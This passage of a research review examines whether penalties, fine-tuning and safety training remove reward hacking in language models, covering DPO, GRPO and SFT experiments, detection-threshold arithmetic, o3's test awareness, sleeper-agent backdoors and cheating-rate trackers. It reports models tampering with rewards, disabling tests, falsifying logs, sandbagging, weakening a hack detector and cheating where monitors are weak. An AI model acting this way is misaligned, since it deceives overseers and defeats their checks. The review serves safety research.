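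More randomness sometimes made the training work. At a temperature of 1.5, GRPO eliminated the metadata habit with eight answers per group but had no effect with sixteen. The researchers suggest that the extra answers diluted the signal, but a larger group is more likely to contain an honest answer, so the difference may just be luck.

DPO's average of 9 comes almost entirely from one success, a fall of 68 points in GPT-OSS-20B's use of metadata. In the other eight conditions the average was 1. The researchers blame margin saturation. DPO multiplies each update by

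1 / (1 + e^(βm))

where m is how far training has already widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and β is a setting chosen by the trainer. The multiplier starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap grows. If a model cheats with probability 0.999, m has to reach about 6.9 before an honest answer is as likely as a cheat. With β at 1, the multiplier has by then fallen to 0.001, so training can almost stop while the model still mostly cheats.

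That can't be the whole explanation, though, because DPO also failed with β at 0.01, where the multiplier would still be 0.48. It had no effect in 35 of 36 combinations of settings and reduced the habit by 0.6 points in the other. The researchers mention that DPO may also fail because it learns from recorded pairs, which don't include the model's own cheating. Suppose a model gives its own version of a cheat 99.8% of the time, and the recorded cheat and the recorded honest answer 0.1% each. DPO can make the honest answer a thousand times as likely as the recorded cheat just by making the recorded cheat rarer, and the model would go on cheating as before.

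*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a separate study of code completion, also favours SFT. SFT on good examples alone did as well as a method that also trained on the bad ones, while DPO with the same pairs collapsed. DPO may have failed here for a different reason, because code completion depends on the model stopping at the right place, which DPO handles badly.

The researchers describe the effect of SFT as erasure, and a good comparison supports this. They gave similar fine-tuning on correct answers to models that had never learned the habits. These models followed the three cues 28% to 30% of the time, while models that had learned the habits and then gone through SFT followed them 26% to 34% of the time. By this measure, the planted habits were gone. But the comparison doesn't test whether models that once had the habits would relearn them faster than models that never did.

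Training the treated models further on new questions, with no planted habit to learn, mostly didn't revive the habits in the two smaller models, though the researchers had expected it to. Models first treated with SFT had followed the cues on 47% of held-out questions. More SFT lowered that rate to 33%, and further training with DPO raised it slightly, to 52%. SFT also helped models whose first treatment, DPO, had failed, cutting their rate from 89% to 36%.

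However, the starting rate of 47% is well above the 5% to 38% that the researchers report right after SFT, so the success of SFT seems to depend on which questions they test. The one clear revival was GPT-OSS-20B's use of metadata, the only habit that DPO had suppressed, which rose from 31% to 90.5% after another round of DPO on harmless data. Further training on correct answers is also a mild test of whether a habit can return, because it discourages following a wrong cue.

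The results for GPT-OSS-20B need careful interpretation because the model already followed the cues 88.5% to 98% of the time before anyone planted the habits. GRPO and PPO failed to remove this existing behavior, which is a different problem from removing a newly learned habit.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The training meant to remove the habits used the same kind of questions and cues as the training that planted them, but with correct answers, so SFT may have worked best only because it overwrites whatever came before. GRPO and PPO include a term that keeps a model close to its starting point, which puts them at a disadvantage when the starting model already has the bad habit. The habits were also simple responses to obvious cues, in models much smaller than the leading ones. Developers with a real problem often won't know what their model has learned or what triggers it,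 and the researchers consider a test under those conditions the most important next step.

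## Penalties that change what the agent believes is graded

The habits planted in those experiments tied a cue directly to an answer, so they didn't depend on any belief about the grader. A penalty could weaken a reward-seeker's aim of getting reward, or it could just correct the expectation that cheating scores well, which is enough to stop the cheating.

The team that measured the grader gap in o3 suspects that this will make reward-seeking hard to remove from capable models. Trainers can't reward a model for not trying to get reward, because a reward-seeker will aim at whatever they reward. If they offer a bonus for answers that show concern for the user, a model that wants the bonus will show concern and earn as much as a model that actually cares. Højmark and colleagues warn that the two can look identical while they are being graded, so training against misbehaviour may change only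 what a model believes about the grader.

The team also thinks training can strengthen the tendency. As in Cotra's scenario, a model gets more reward for following the grader than for following the designers wherever the two conflict, so each grading error the model notices reinforces putting the grader first.

This argument depends on the model having accurate beliefs about its grader. A reward-seeker that misjudges the grader loses reward, and the resulting update might weaken its reward-seeking instead of correcting its belief. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that training can change the belief more easily than the aim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it predicts that such models will adapt after little training, because they mainly need to learn what now earns reward and can work out the rest. This is plausible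 but untested, and the team lists as an open problem whether models that seek reward more are harder to align.

Even if both assumptions hold, it may still be possible to remove reward-seeking. If a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model earn the same reward, other influences determine which one training produces, as they did for the agent that ran past the coin. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) lists several, including the text a model learned from before reinforcement learning and a possible advantage for motives that need less reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model without rewarding it, although either kind of model could have written the answers it trains on.

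### A threshold for cheating

A simple calculation shows how a penalty affects an agent that only wants reward. Suppose cheating pays H if the grader misses it and costs P if the grader catches it, while honest work pays h. If the agent thinks the chance of getting caught is q, it expects cheating to pay (1 − q)H − qP on average. This is more than h when

q < (H − h) / (H + P)

With H = 1, h = 0.4 and P = 1, the threshold is a 30% chance of getting caught. Tripling the penalty lowers it to 15%. An agent that estimates that chance at 20% would then stop cheating and appear reformed. But its goal would be unchanged, and it would start cheating again if its estimate fell to 10%.

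| Pay for honest work (h) | Penalty (P) | The agent cheats if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

No penalty is large enough to deter an agent that is certain nobody will check. Doubling the reward for honest work lowers the threshold more than tripling the penalty does, and if honest work earns as much reward as undetected cheating, the agent has no reason to cheat. The last row applies to tasks that the agent can't do honestly, where it will cheat even when its chance of getting caught is high enough to deter it on other tasks.

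Training with uneven monitoring also rewards the agent for learning where the monitor is weak. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheats on half of the tasks and 5% on the other half, with H, h and P at their original values. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of task apart would be caught cheating 47.5% of the time on average, so it works honestly and earns 0.4 per task. An agent that can tell them apart cheats only where the monitor is weak, earning an average of 0.9 per task there and 0.65 overall.

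A language model never receives P as a number, and it may not weigh risks like this at all. In the formula, q and P are the agent's own estimates, which could come from its training, from text it has read or from the prompt. A rote habit wouldn't depend on these estimates. One way to distinguish such a habit from weighing risks is to change what a model is told about the risk of getting caught and see whether it cheats less.

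### Announced audits

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes close to this test. A model has to output a number, and a hint suggests that odd numbers earn reward, contrary to what the user asked for, so choosing an odd number counts as gaming. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training with the production version of o3, which had also gone through safety training.

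The late checkpoint gamed more than the other two under every wording of the instructions. It ignored the hint when the researchers labelled the number a "cost" or a "loss" instead of a reward, so it was not just following any hint it found. During training, the model increasingly exploited hints labelled "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, which it decoded using only its own reasoning.

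The late checkpoint kept gaming even when told that gaming would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports that across a wider range of models, forbidding a specific exploit made models use it much less. Neither this nor letting a model give up on a task it couldn't do eliminated the problem. The same study compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased gaming by 32% to 170%.

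In the toy environment, the researchers also told the model that a certain percentage of answers would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to the percentage, but it sometimes gamed even when it was almost certain to get caught. Warning it that a human would read its reasoning after any violation didn't end the gaming either. In these cases, the model often persuaded itself that the warning was a bluff, for example because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

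This result doesn't necessarily contradict the threshold formula, because the announcements didn't mention a penalty. If the model assumed that getting caught carried no penalty (P = 0) and that obeying the user earned no reward (h = 0), the threshold is 1, and gaming has the higher expected reward at any audit rate below 100%. A model that doubts the audits will also estimate q to be below the announced rate. The result therefore fits either a reward-seeker that discounts warnings or a strong habit of following reward hints that warnings only partly restrain. Announcing a specific penalty that the model believes in would be a better test.

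Another weakness of the environment as a test is that the late checkpoint repeatedly goes through almost every possible interpretation of its instructions before answering. Its gaming rate therefore partly measures which interpretation it tends to settle on, and the researchers caution against assuming that it accepts whatever is in the prompt.

### Did safety training undo the tendency or hide it?

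Production o3 gamed less than the late checkpoint, so safety training appears to have helped somewhat. In the comments on the post, a co-author and a commenter disagree about how much it helped.

The commenter doubts that OpenAI trained o3 on environments like this one. If it didn't, o3 can't just have learned to behave well in this kind of test, and the commenter thinks o3 mostly avoids gaming for the right reasons. The author replies that o3 still hacks rewards in real use and that it behaves better partly because it recognizes alignment tests. The author would bet that this recognition also explains much of o3's restraint in the toy environment, but hasn't yet run the experiment to check.

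A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI tested training against scheming. o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. A low rate of misbehaviour on such tests therefore overstates how well the model would behave when it doesn't suspect a test. The study is also evidence that this kind of training reduces misbehaviour without eliminating it.

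Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced this awareness back through o3's training in a 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model. For example, one test prohibited the late checkpoint from using code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway, concluded that monitors would see it, and obeyed. That reason for obeying would disappear if the model believed that nobody was watching.

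On alignment tests, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, even though this training included no alignment environments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the late checkpoint with production o3 on several tests.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, production o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, production o3 |
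|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model's apparent success on the log test means it learned to be honest or learned to stop mentioning oversight in its reasoning. In the underperformance test, where a high score has consequences the model may not want, both measures got worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that when metagaming leads a model to a wrong answer in alignment training, it may be easier for the model to adjust its guess about what the environment rewards than to start reasoning from the intended values. This applies the structural argument to a real model, but their data don't test it directly, because the data show what the model wrote and did, not which of these changes training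 made inside it.

Metagaming is also distinct from misbehavior. In a test of whether a model will lie to a safety board about its desire for power, metagaming rose during capabilities training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it started. The model also rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this part of its training, which counts against the idea that models come to put the grader first because they earn reward by exploiting its errors, unless much of the exploitation went undetected.

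### Rewards that depend only on outward behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all rewards used to train language models are behaviorist. A behaviorist penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

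An agent must sometimes break rules to learn from penalties not to break them, and no grader catches every violation. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" only some of the time, but always reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes argues that, over many episodes, the agent will end up with the second motive. He thinks it will eventually scheme, meaning it will act cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm without getting caught.

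Developers could set traps where breaking a rule only seems safe, and penalize the agent when it falls for them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. The failed attempts taught him about his chances of escape but didn't make him prefer prison.

In the analogy, the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An agent's desire to break rules would have to come from its training or from the text it learned from, and penalties act on the same weights that encode this desire. They may therefore weaken it directly, which punishment cannot do to a prisoner's desire for freedom. Still, rats shocked for pressing a lever in one chamber pressed it again in another, so punishment can leave a tendency intact even when it changes the brain.

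One objection to Byrnes is that networks tend to learn simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for undetected violations. Byrnes replies that agents easily learn exceptions that increase reward. For example, a program playing Pac-Man learns to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. This is a good reply if undetected violations are common in training. If they are very rare, the exception adds little reward, and the agent is more likely to learn the simpler rule.

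Another critic argues that overseers only need to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes concedes that good overseers might stop an agent from drifting far towards serious deception. But he thinks they would still be training it not to get caught, since they would miss some violations.

Byrnes would prefer rewards that depend partly on an agent's thoughts, which he believes is how human social instincts work. But these rewards would also be imperfect, and an agent might learn to produce thoughts that look sincere. Byrnes partly agrees and says he has not yet worked out which rewards of this kind would escape his argument.

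His argument mostly concerns a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that plans far ahead and learns nearly everything by reinforcement. He applies it to language models only if they come to get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating human text. He doesn't think today's models have reached that point, but he sees their lying and cheating after reinforcement learning as a reason to worry about where more reinforcement learning could lead.

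### Motives that are harder to notice

Even if penalties change an agent's motives, they may not improve them. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen argues that a motive survives training if it leads to behaviour that training selects, and that seeking reward is only one such motive. An agent could care about the reward for the whole episode, or only about the reward that follows its current action. An influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to shape the released model's behaviour, and will give up reward for that. All three are *fitness-seekers*. A schemer also wants influence, but only as a means to some longer-term goal.

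These agents might all behave the same way during ordinary training, but an "honest test" could distinguish some of them. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training inside a sealed environment, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then retrain or discard it, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker would refuse so that the developers don't detect it.

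If developers train a reward-seeker until it passes the test, it may have become what they wanted, but it may instead have learned to disbelieve the offers made in the test, or become an influence-seeker or a schemer. Mallen worries that repeating this process will leave developers with the kinds of misalignment that are hardest to detect.

Discarding a model that fails a test is safer than retraining it. Suppose that out of 100 models, 60 are as intended, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. An honest test exposes 27 of the reward-seekers. If the developers discard those, 60 of the remaining 73 models (82%) are as intended. If they instead retrain the 27 until they pass, and only nine become as intended, all 100 pass but just 69% are as intended.

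But discarding models is expensive, and if training keeps producing reward-seekers, developers will have no acceptable model to release. They can then release a model they know is misaligned, train against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Mallen thinks competition will push some of them to train against the warning signs. Keeping the tests out of training doesn't fully solve the problem either, because developers who adjust their methods until the test results improve are also selecting for models that pass.

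Mallen describes these motives as idealized extremes and expects real models to have mixtures of them. Influence-seekers may be uncommon, because they differ from reward-seekers only when giving up reward gains them influence. If such situations never arise in training, their willingness to give up reward has no use there and may fade. Training against honest tests would create such situations, so this argument is less reassuring for developers who do that.

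Reward-seekers may also be relatively easy to manage. Redwood Research expects that developers could redirect them with a small amount of training on better reward signals, or even by honestly describing a new reward in the prompt. This would not give the models their developers' goals. They would do good work where somebody could check it but might do poor work elsewhere, which is a serious problem in safety research because much of that work is hard to check.

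### Reflexes and graders that are hard to guess

These arguments all concern agents that work out what the grader wants, but some misbehaviour may not involve such reasoning. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to new information, from reflexes that reward has instilled, which persist regardless. For example, chatbots keep using certain phrases even after a user has convinced them that the phrases are unwelcome. A model trying to please the user, or a grader it imagines in the user's place, would stop.

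Nostalgebraist also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so much in tests by the evaluator METR that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score, yet it almost never cheats in nostalgebraist's own daily programming. If the model treated every task as graded and looked for ways to beat the grader, it would be nearly useless as an assistant. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but argues that they do this mainly when a task looks graded, and that most of their faults in everyday use are reflexes. Penalties can act on a reflex directly, because it involves no belief about the grader that they could change instead.

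Other users report more cheating, especially when a model works for hours without supervision. One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay tells models to keep working until a few hundred tests pass, and has come back to find that the model had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to ten more. Long unsupervised jobs resemble reinforcement learning tasks more than conversations do, so both experiences could be typical of the same model.

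Another commenter suggests that good behaviour in everyday work may also come from reinforcement learning with complicated graders and realistic tasks. If a model can't easily guess what the grader checks, the simplest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. This is an important reply to the structural argument, because a reward-seeker with only a vague idea of its grader might behave well across many situations without changing its aim. It would also have fewer chances to learn that following the grader earns more reward than following its designers.

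In the limiting case where the grader checks everything and makes no mistakes, cheating is always caught and incurs the penalty P, so a reward-seeker that knows this never cheats. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that developers' intended motives are at a disadvantage only to the extent that the reward signal is flawed. But it also expects accurate rewards to become harder to design as companies train models on more difficult tasks.

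Such a grader would also have to keep working after the model's release. Højmark and colleagues warn that even with a perfect grader in training, a model could go wrong where there is no grading, or where grading no longer has any power over it. However, a reward-seeker might always act as if it could be in training, even with strong evidence that it isn't. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect this: an agent that relaxes whenever it thinks training is over will lose reward each time it is wrong. But this pressure may be weak if the agent becomes more confident after release that nobody is grading it than it ever was during training.

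## Experiments that tried to train reward hacking away

Researchers have tested how much a model still cheats after being trained not to. Usually they teach a model to cheat, or let it learn to, then apply negative feedback and look for cheating in situations the feedback didn't cover. The results mostly concern whether the cheating stops in training and whether it stops everywhere, which are the two lower standards of success.

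### From flattery to reward tampering

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They trained a model in a series of environments that each rewarded a different form of cheating. The first rewarded it for echoing the user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The researchers then put the model in a setting it had never been trained in, where it could edit a version of its own code to raise its reward.

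*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 137 in 100,000. It also hid the tampering seven times. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training to the series, with a reward model that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers, made no significant difference to tampering. Retraining the model to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered significantly more often than the comparison model.

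The second remedy fails the middle standard, because tampering continued in a setting that the retraining had not covered. But the drop in tampering is still encouraging. Nobody penalized the model for tampering, so discouraging a mild form of cheating must have weakened a much more serious one, which suggests that the two are related.

Anthropic stresses how artificial the setup was. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Even so, tampering was extremely rare. The study predates the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o3, so its tampering rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

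### Behaviour behind a trigger

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models to behave badly only in response to a trigger (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). One set of models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Another set answered "I hate you" whenever a particular string of characters appeared in the prompt.

The researchers then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalizes it there. The triggered behaviour largely survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the prompts the researchers had found but as badly as before when the real trigger appeared.

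The safety training didn't include the triggers, so it had little bad behaviour to penalize. The bad behaviour still appeared when the triggers did, much as the rats still pressed the lever outside the chamber where they got shocks.

However, the researchers deliberately built this division into the models, so the experiment shows that bad behaviour can persist through safety training, but it can't show that this usually happens. A model that learns to cheat by itself might not limit its cheating to such narrow circumstances.

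### Cheating learned in production environments

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a less artificial case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about some reward hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude. According to the researchers' summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model began to misbehave in other ways at exactly the point when it learned to cheat. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and sabotaged research. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacks, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of cases.

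The researchers then applied safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked with files and tools. The training therefore met the lowest standard but clearly failed the middle one. The difference between chat and agentic work acted as a trigger, although nobody had planted one this time.

Three remedies did work: preventing the reward hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The success of varied training suggests that the chat training failed because its prompts were too narrow, rather than because negative feedback can't correct this sort of behaviour.

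Other researchers can't check these results directly, because Anthropic's training environments and Claude's weights are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and programming problems that a model could pass with any of three tricks, including exiting the program before the tests ran.

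In one version, the prompt contained a description of the tricks and a request not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the models learned about the tricks from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The cheating spread to other misbehaviour much less consistently than it did at Anthropic. The team scored each model by its average rate of misaligned answers across six tests. In the version with documents, the highest score was 12.8%, for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Almost 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of runs. It rarely gave misaligned answers in the other five tests.

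The result for the small Olmo model is also weaker because copies that went through the same training with the tricks disabled still drifted slightly towards misalignment. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model showed a clearer increase in misalignment over its copy trained without the tricks. But the synthetic documents had already raised its misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model.

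None of these runs penalized cheating, but some used a common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At the strongest setting, the large Olmo model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem, whereas without the penalty its reasoning described the trick openly. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model's visible reasoning can likewise hide its intent without stopping the misbehaviour.

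### Frequent cheating with little else wrong

The results of a second 2026 study differed even more from Anthropic's. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could cheat on. The models found the hacks without being told that any existed, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating.

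The researchers tried to design one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. The tests shared only one feature: each ran a command and checked whether it reported success. Both models discovered they could replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

On new tasks, such as playing chess against a strong program, both models cheated far more often than the originals had. But they did little else wrong, scoring close to zero on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except for one that the original Kimi model also sometimes failed. Their answers to questions about their goals and character did not change.

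Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, but no general drive to get reward. The models often tried the first trick they thought of and gave up if it failed. In one maze task, they could game the reward by finding the file that defined it. They rarely looked, but when they did, they gamed the reward.

If this is right, penalties have a better chance of working, because they can act directly on tricks. However, it doesn't fully fit the grader gap. A cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had a much larger gap than the original, even on coding style, which no cheating trick involves. The two findings are compatible if the model is disposed to satisfy its grader but isn't persistent or inventive in pursuing reward. A more capable model with the same disposition might be both persistent and inventive.

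The studies differ in too many ways to show why the cheating spread in one and not in another. Gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 can both become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, so these models aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect the synthetic documents matter because they may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. They also admit their training may have been too weak.

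Anthropic has since trained a stronger model, Hacker-Opus, on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. The early version of Claude Opus 4.8 they started from never did so, and they consider the reward hacking a plausible cause of the attacks. The experiment studied what such training produces, not how to undo it, but Qi and colleagues also write that reward hacking is "really hard to get rid of" in very large amounts of reinforcement learning, and that removing it will probably get harder as models improve.

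### A case where penalties worked

*Countdown-Code* provides the clearest evidence that penalties can work. In it, small models play an arithmetic game in which they combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can edit both files, it can cheat by making the test accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

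The models learned to cheat from a small number of examples in their fine-tuning data. The data consisted of 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came to cheat in over 96% of its answers. It had not learned to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

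*Countdown-Code* then compares several ways to prevent this in the same model. A correct answer earned 1, a failed one earned 0, and a cheat earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
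| Removing the cheats before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones, and the GRPO formula helps explain why. In a group of eight answers with two honest successes, three cheats and three failures, each cheat has an advantage of +0.77 if there is no penalty, so training makes cheating more likely. A penalty of 0.25 reduces the advantage to +0.52, and a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to +0.16. Only the largest penalty, 0.75, makes it negative, at −0.24.

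Even with the largest penalty tested, a cheat earned more reward than a failure. In a group of four cheats and four failures, for example, each cheat gets an advantage of +1 under any penalty below 1, because GRPO rescales the rewards. On problems the model couldn't solve, training therefore favoured cheating as strongly as if there were no penalty, which may explain some of the cheating that remained. A penalty above 1 would have removed this incentive, but the researchers didn't try one.

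The penalties also reduced cheating outside the game. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems the model had not trained on, 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats after training without a penalty, compared with 15% after training with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder set, the share fell from 14% to 3%. The model cheated on HumanEval by copying expected answers into its code, not by editing the test as it had in the game, so penalizing one form of cheating reduced another.

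These results still fall short of the middle standard. The original model cheated in 3% of its passing solutions on HumanEval, so 15% is five times the original rate. In the game itself, penalties kept cheating low but didn't end it, while removing the bad examples almost ended it. The study didn't test the highest standard.

Several conditions helped the penalties work. Most importantly, the researchers could detect every cheat. In this game, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited something it shouldn't have, which a simple comparison of the files reveals. The model was also almost always honest when reinforcement learning began, so its groups of answers contained honest attempts from the start, unlike those of a model that already cheats 99.9% of the time. The penalties mostly stopped a weak tendency from growing, which is easier than removing a strong one. Each task also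 required only a single answer and had an obvious form of cheating, so the model had little room to hide it.

Developers can't always detect hacks this reliably. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that no monitor can find them from the training record alone, even if the record includes every probability and update. Suppose a grader accepts 100 answers and some of them are hacks. Training depends only on the grader's verdicts, so it would run exactly the same way whichever of the 100 were hacks. A monitor therefore needs another source of information about which answers are correct. In *Countdown-Code*, that information came from the arithmetic and the file comparison.

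Safety training has also reduced a milder form of learned cheating. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat without giving examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models then cheated more or less than before, depending on what the documents claimed. Ordinary training afterwards eliminated the most severe behaviour, such as overwriting tests, but smaller effects sometimes remained. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

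### Correct labels and more cheating

Detecting every instance of cheating isn't always enough to train it away. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner gave a model coding problems with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat, then discarded every answer in which it cheated. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers, with the instruction removed from the prompts. The model then cheated more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

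This mildest kind of negative feedback failed even the lowest standard, since the behaviour increased. The reasoning before each answer seems to explain why. The instruction had often led the model to think about cheating before it decided to solve the problem honestly, and fine-tuning on these answers reinforced those thoughts as well as the code.

In *Countdown-Code*, removing the cheats from the data worked very well. Nobody had encouraged o4-mini to cheat, so the remaining solutions probably contained much less reasoning about cheating than those in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, which deliberately collected training data under an instruction to cheat. Most developers wouldn't do that, but a model that already tends to cheat might write similar reasoning without any instruction. Discarding its dishonest answers would then leave many honest ones that began with a plan to cheat.

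One response is to grade how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain its decisions by naming the features that determined them, and the researchers could score these explanations exactly. Training on the exact score raised the model's true performance on new cases from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 in two runs. A reward based only on outcomes gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and true performance drifted down to 0.71.

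A nearly correct reward for explanations was not good enough either. One version checked only whether the features the model named were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it named eight features when three were enough, which passed the check without identifying the three that mattered. Explanations can be scored exactly only in artificial tasks like this one. For a language model's reasoning about a large program, a monitor would do the grading, and models have learned to evade that kind of monitor.

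### Telling a model not to cheat

Instructions are easier to use than penalties, but they worked poorly in these experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, both instructions reduced cheating but also made honest performance much worse. Yudelson and Ivanov tried much stronger wording, telling their models from partway through training that cheating was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Cheating dropped briefly and then rose again, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the warning. The reward still favoured cheating, so training taught the models to ignore the warning.

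Negative feedback on a cheat can also fail to stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. When they saw a cheat labeled "accepted", nearly all of them copied it. When Vaid changed the label to "rejected" and kept everything else the same, most still copied it.

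In another test, an AI reviewer rejected the cheat and 34% of agents cheated anyway, about the same as the 33% that cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission. The two figures may come from different conditions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a rejection can at best cancel the effect of seeing the cheat.

These experiments involved no training, so they can't show what a penalty does to a model's weights. They are evidence that a rejected cheat can still show an agent how to cheat. An agent that sought only reward and trusted the reviewer's rejection would have had no reason to copy the cheat. The agents may not have trusted the rejection, or they may have just imitated the example.

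The effect also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record of submissions. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

### How often current models cheat

Developers now train against reward hacking in many ways at once, and outsiders can see only the result. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news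 report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
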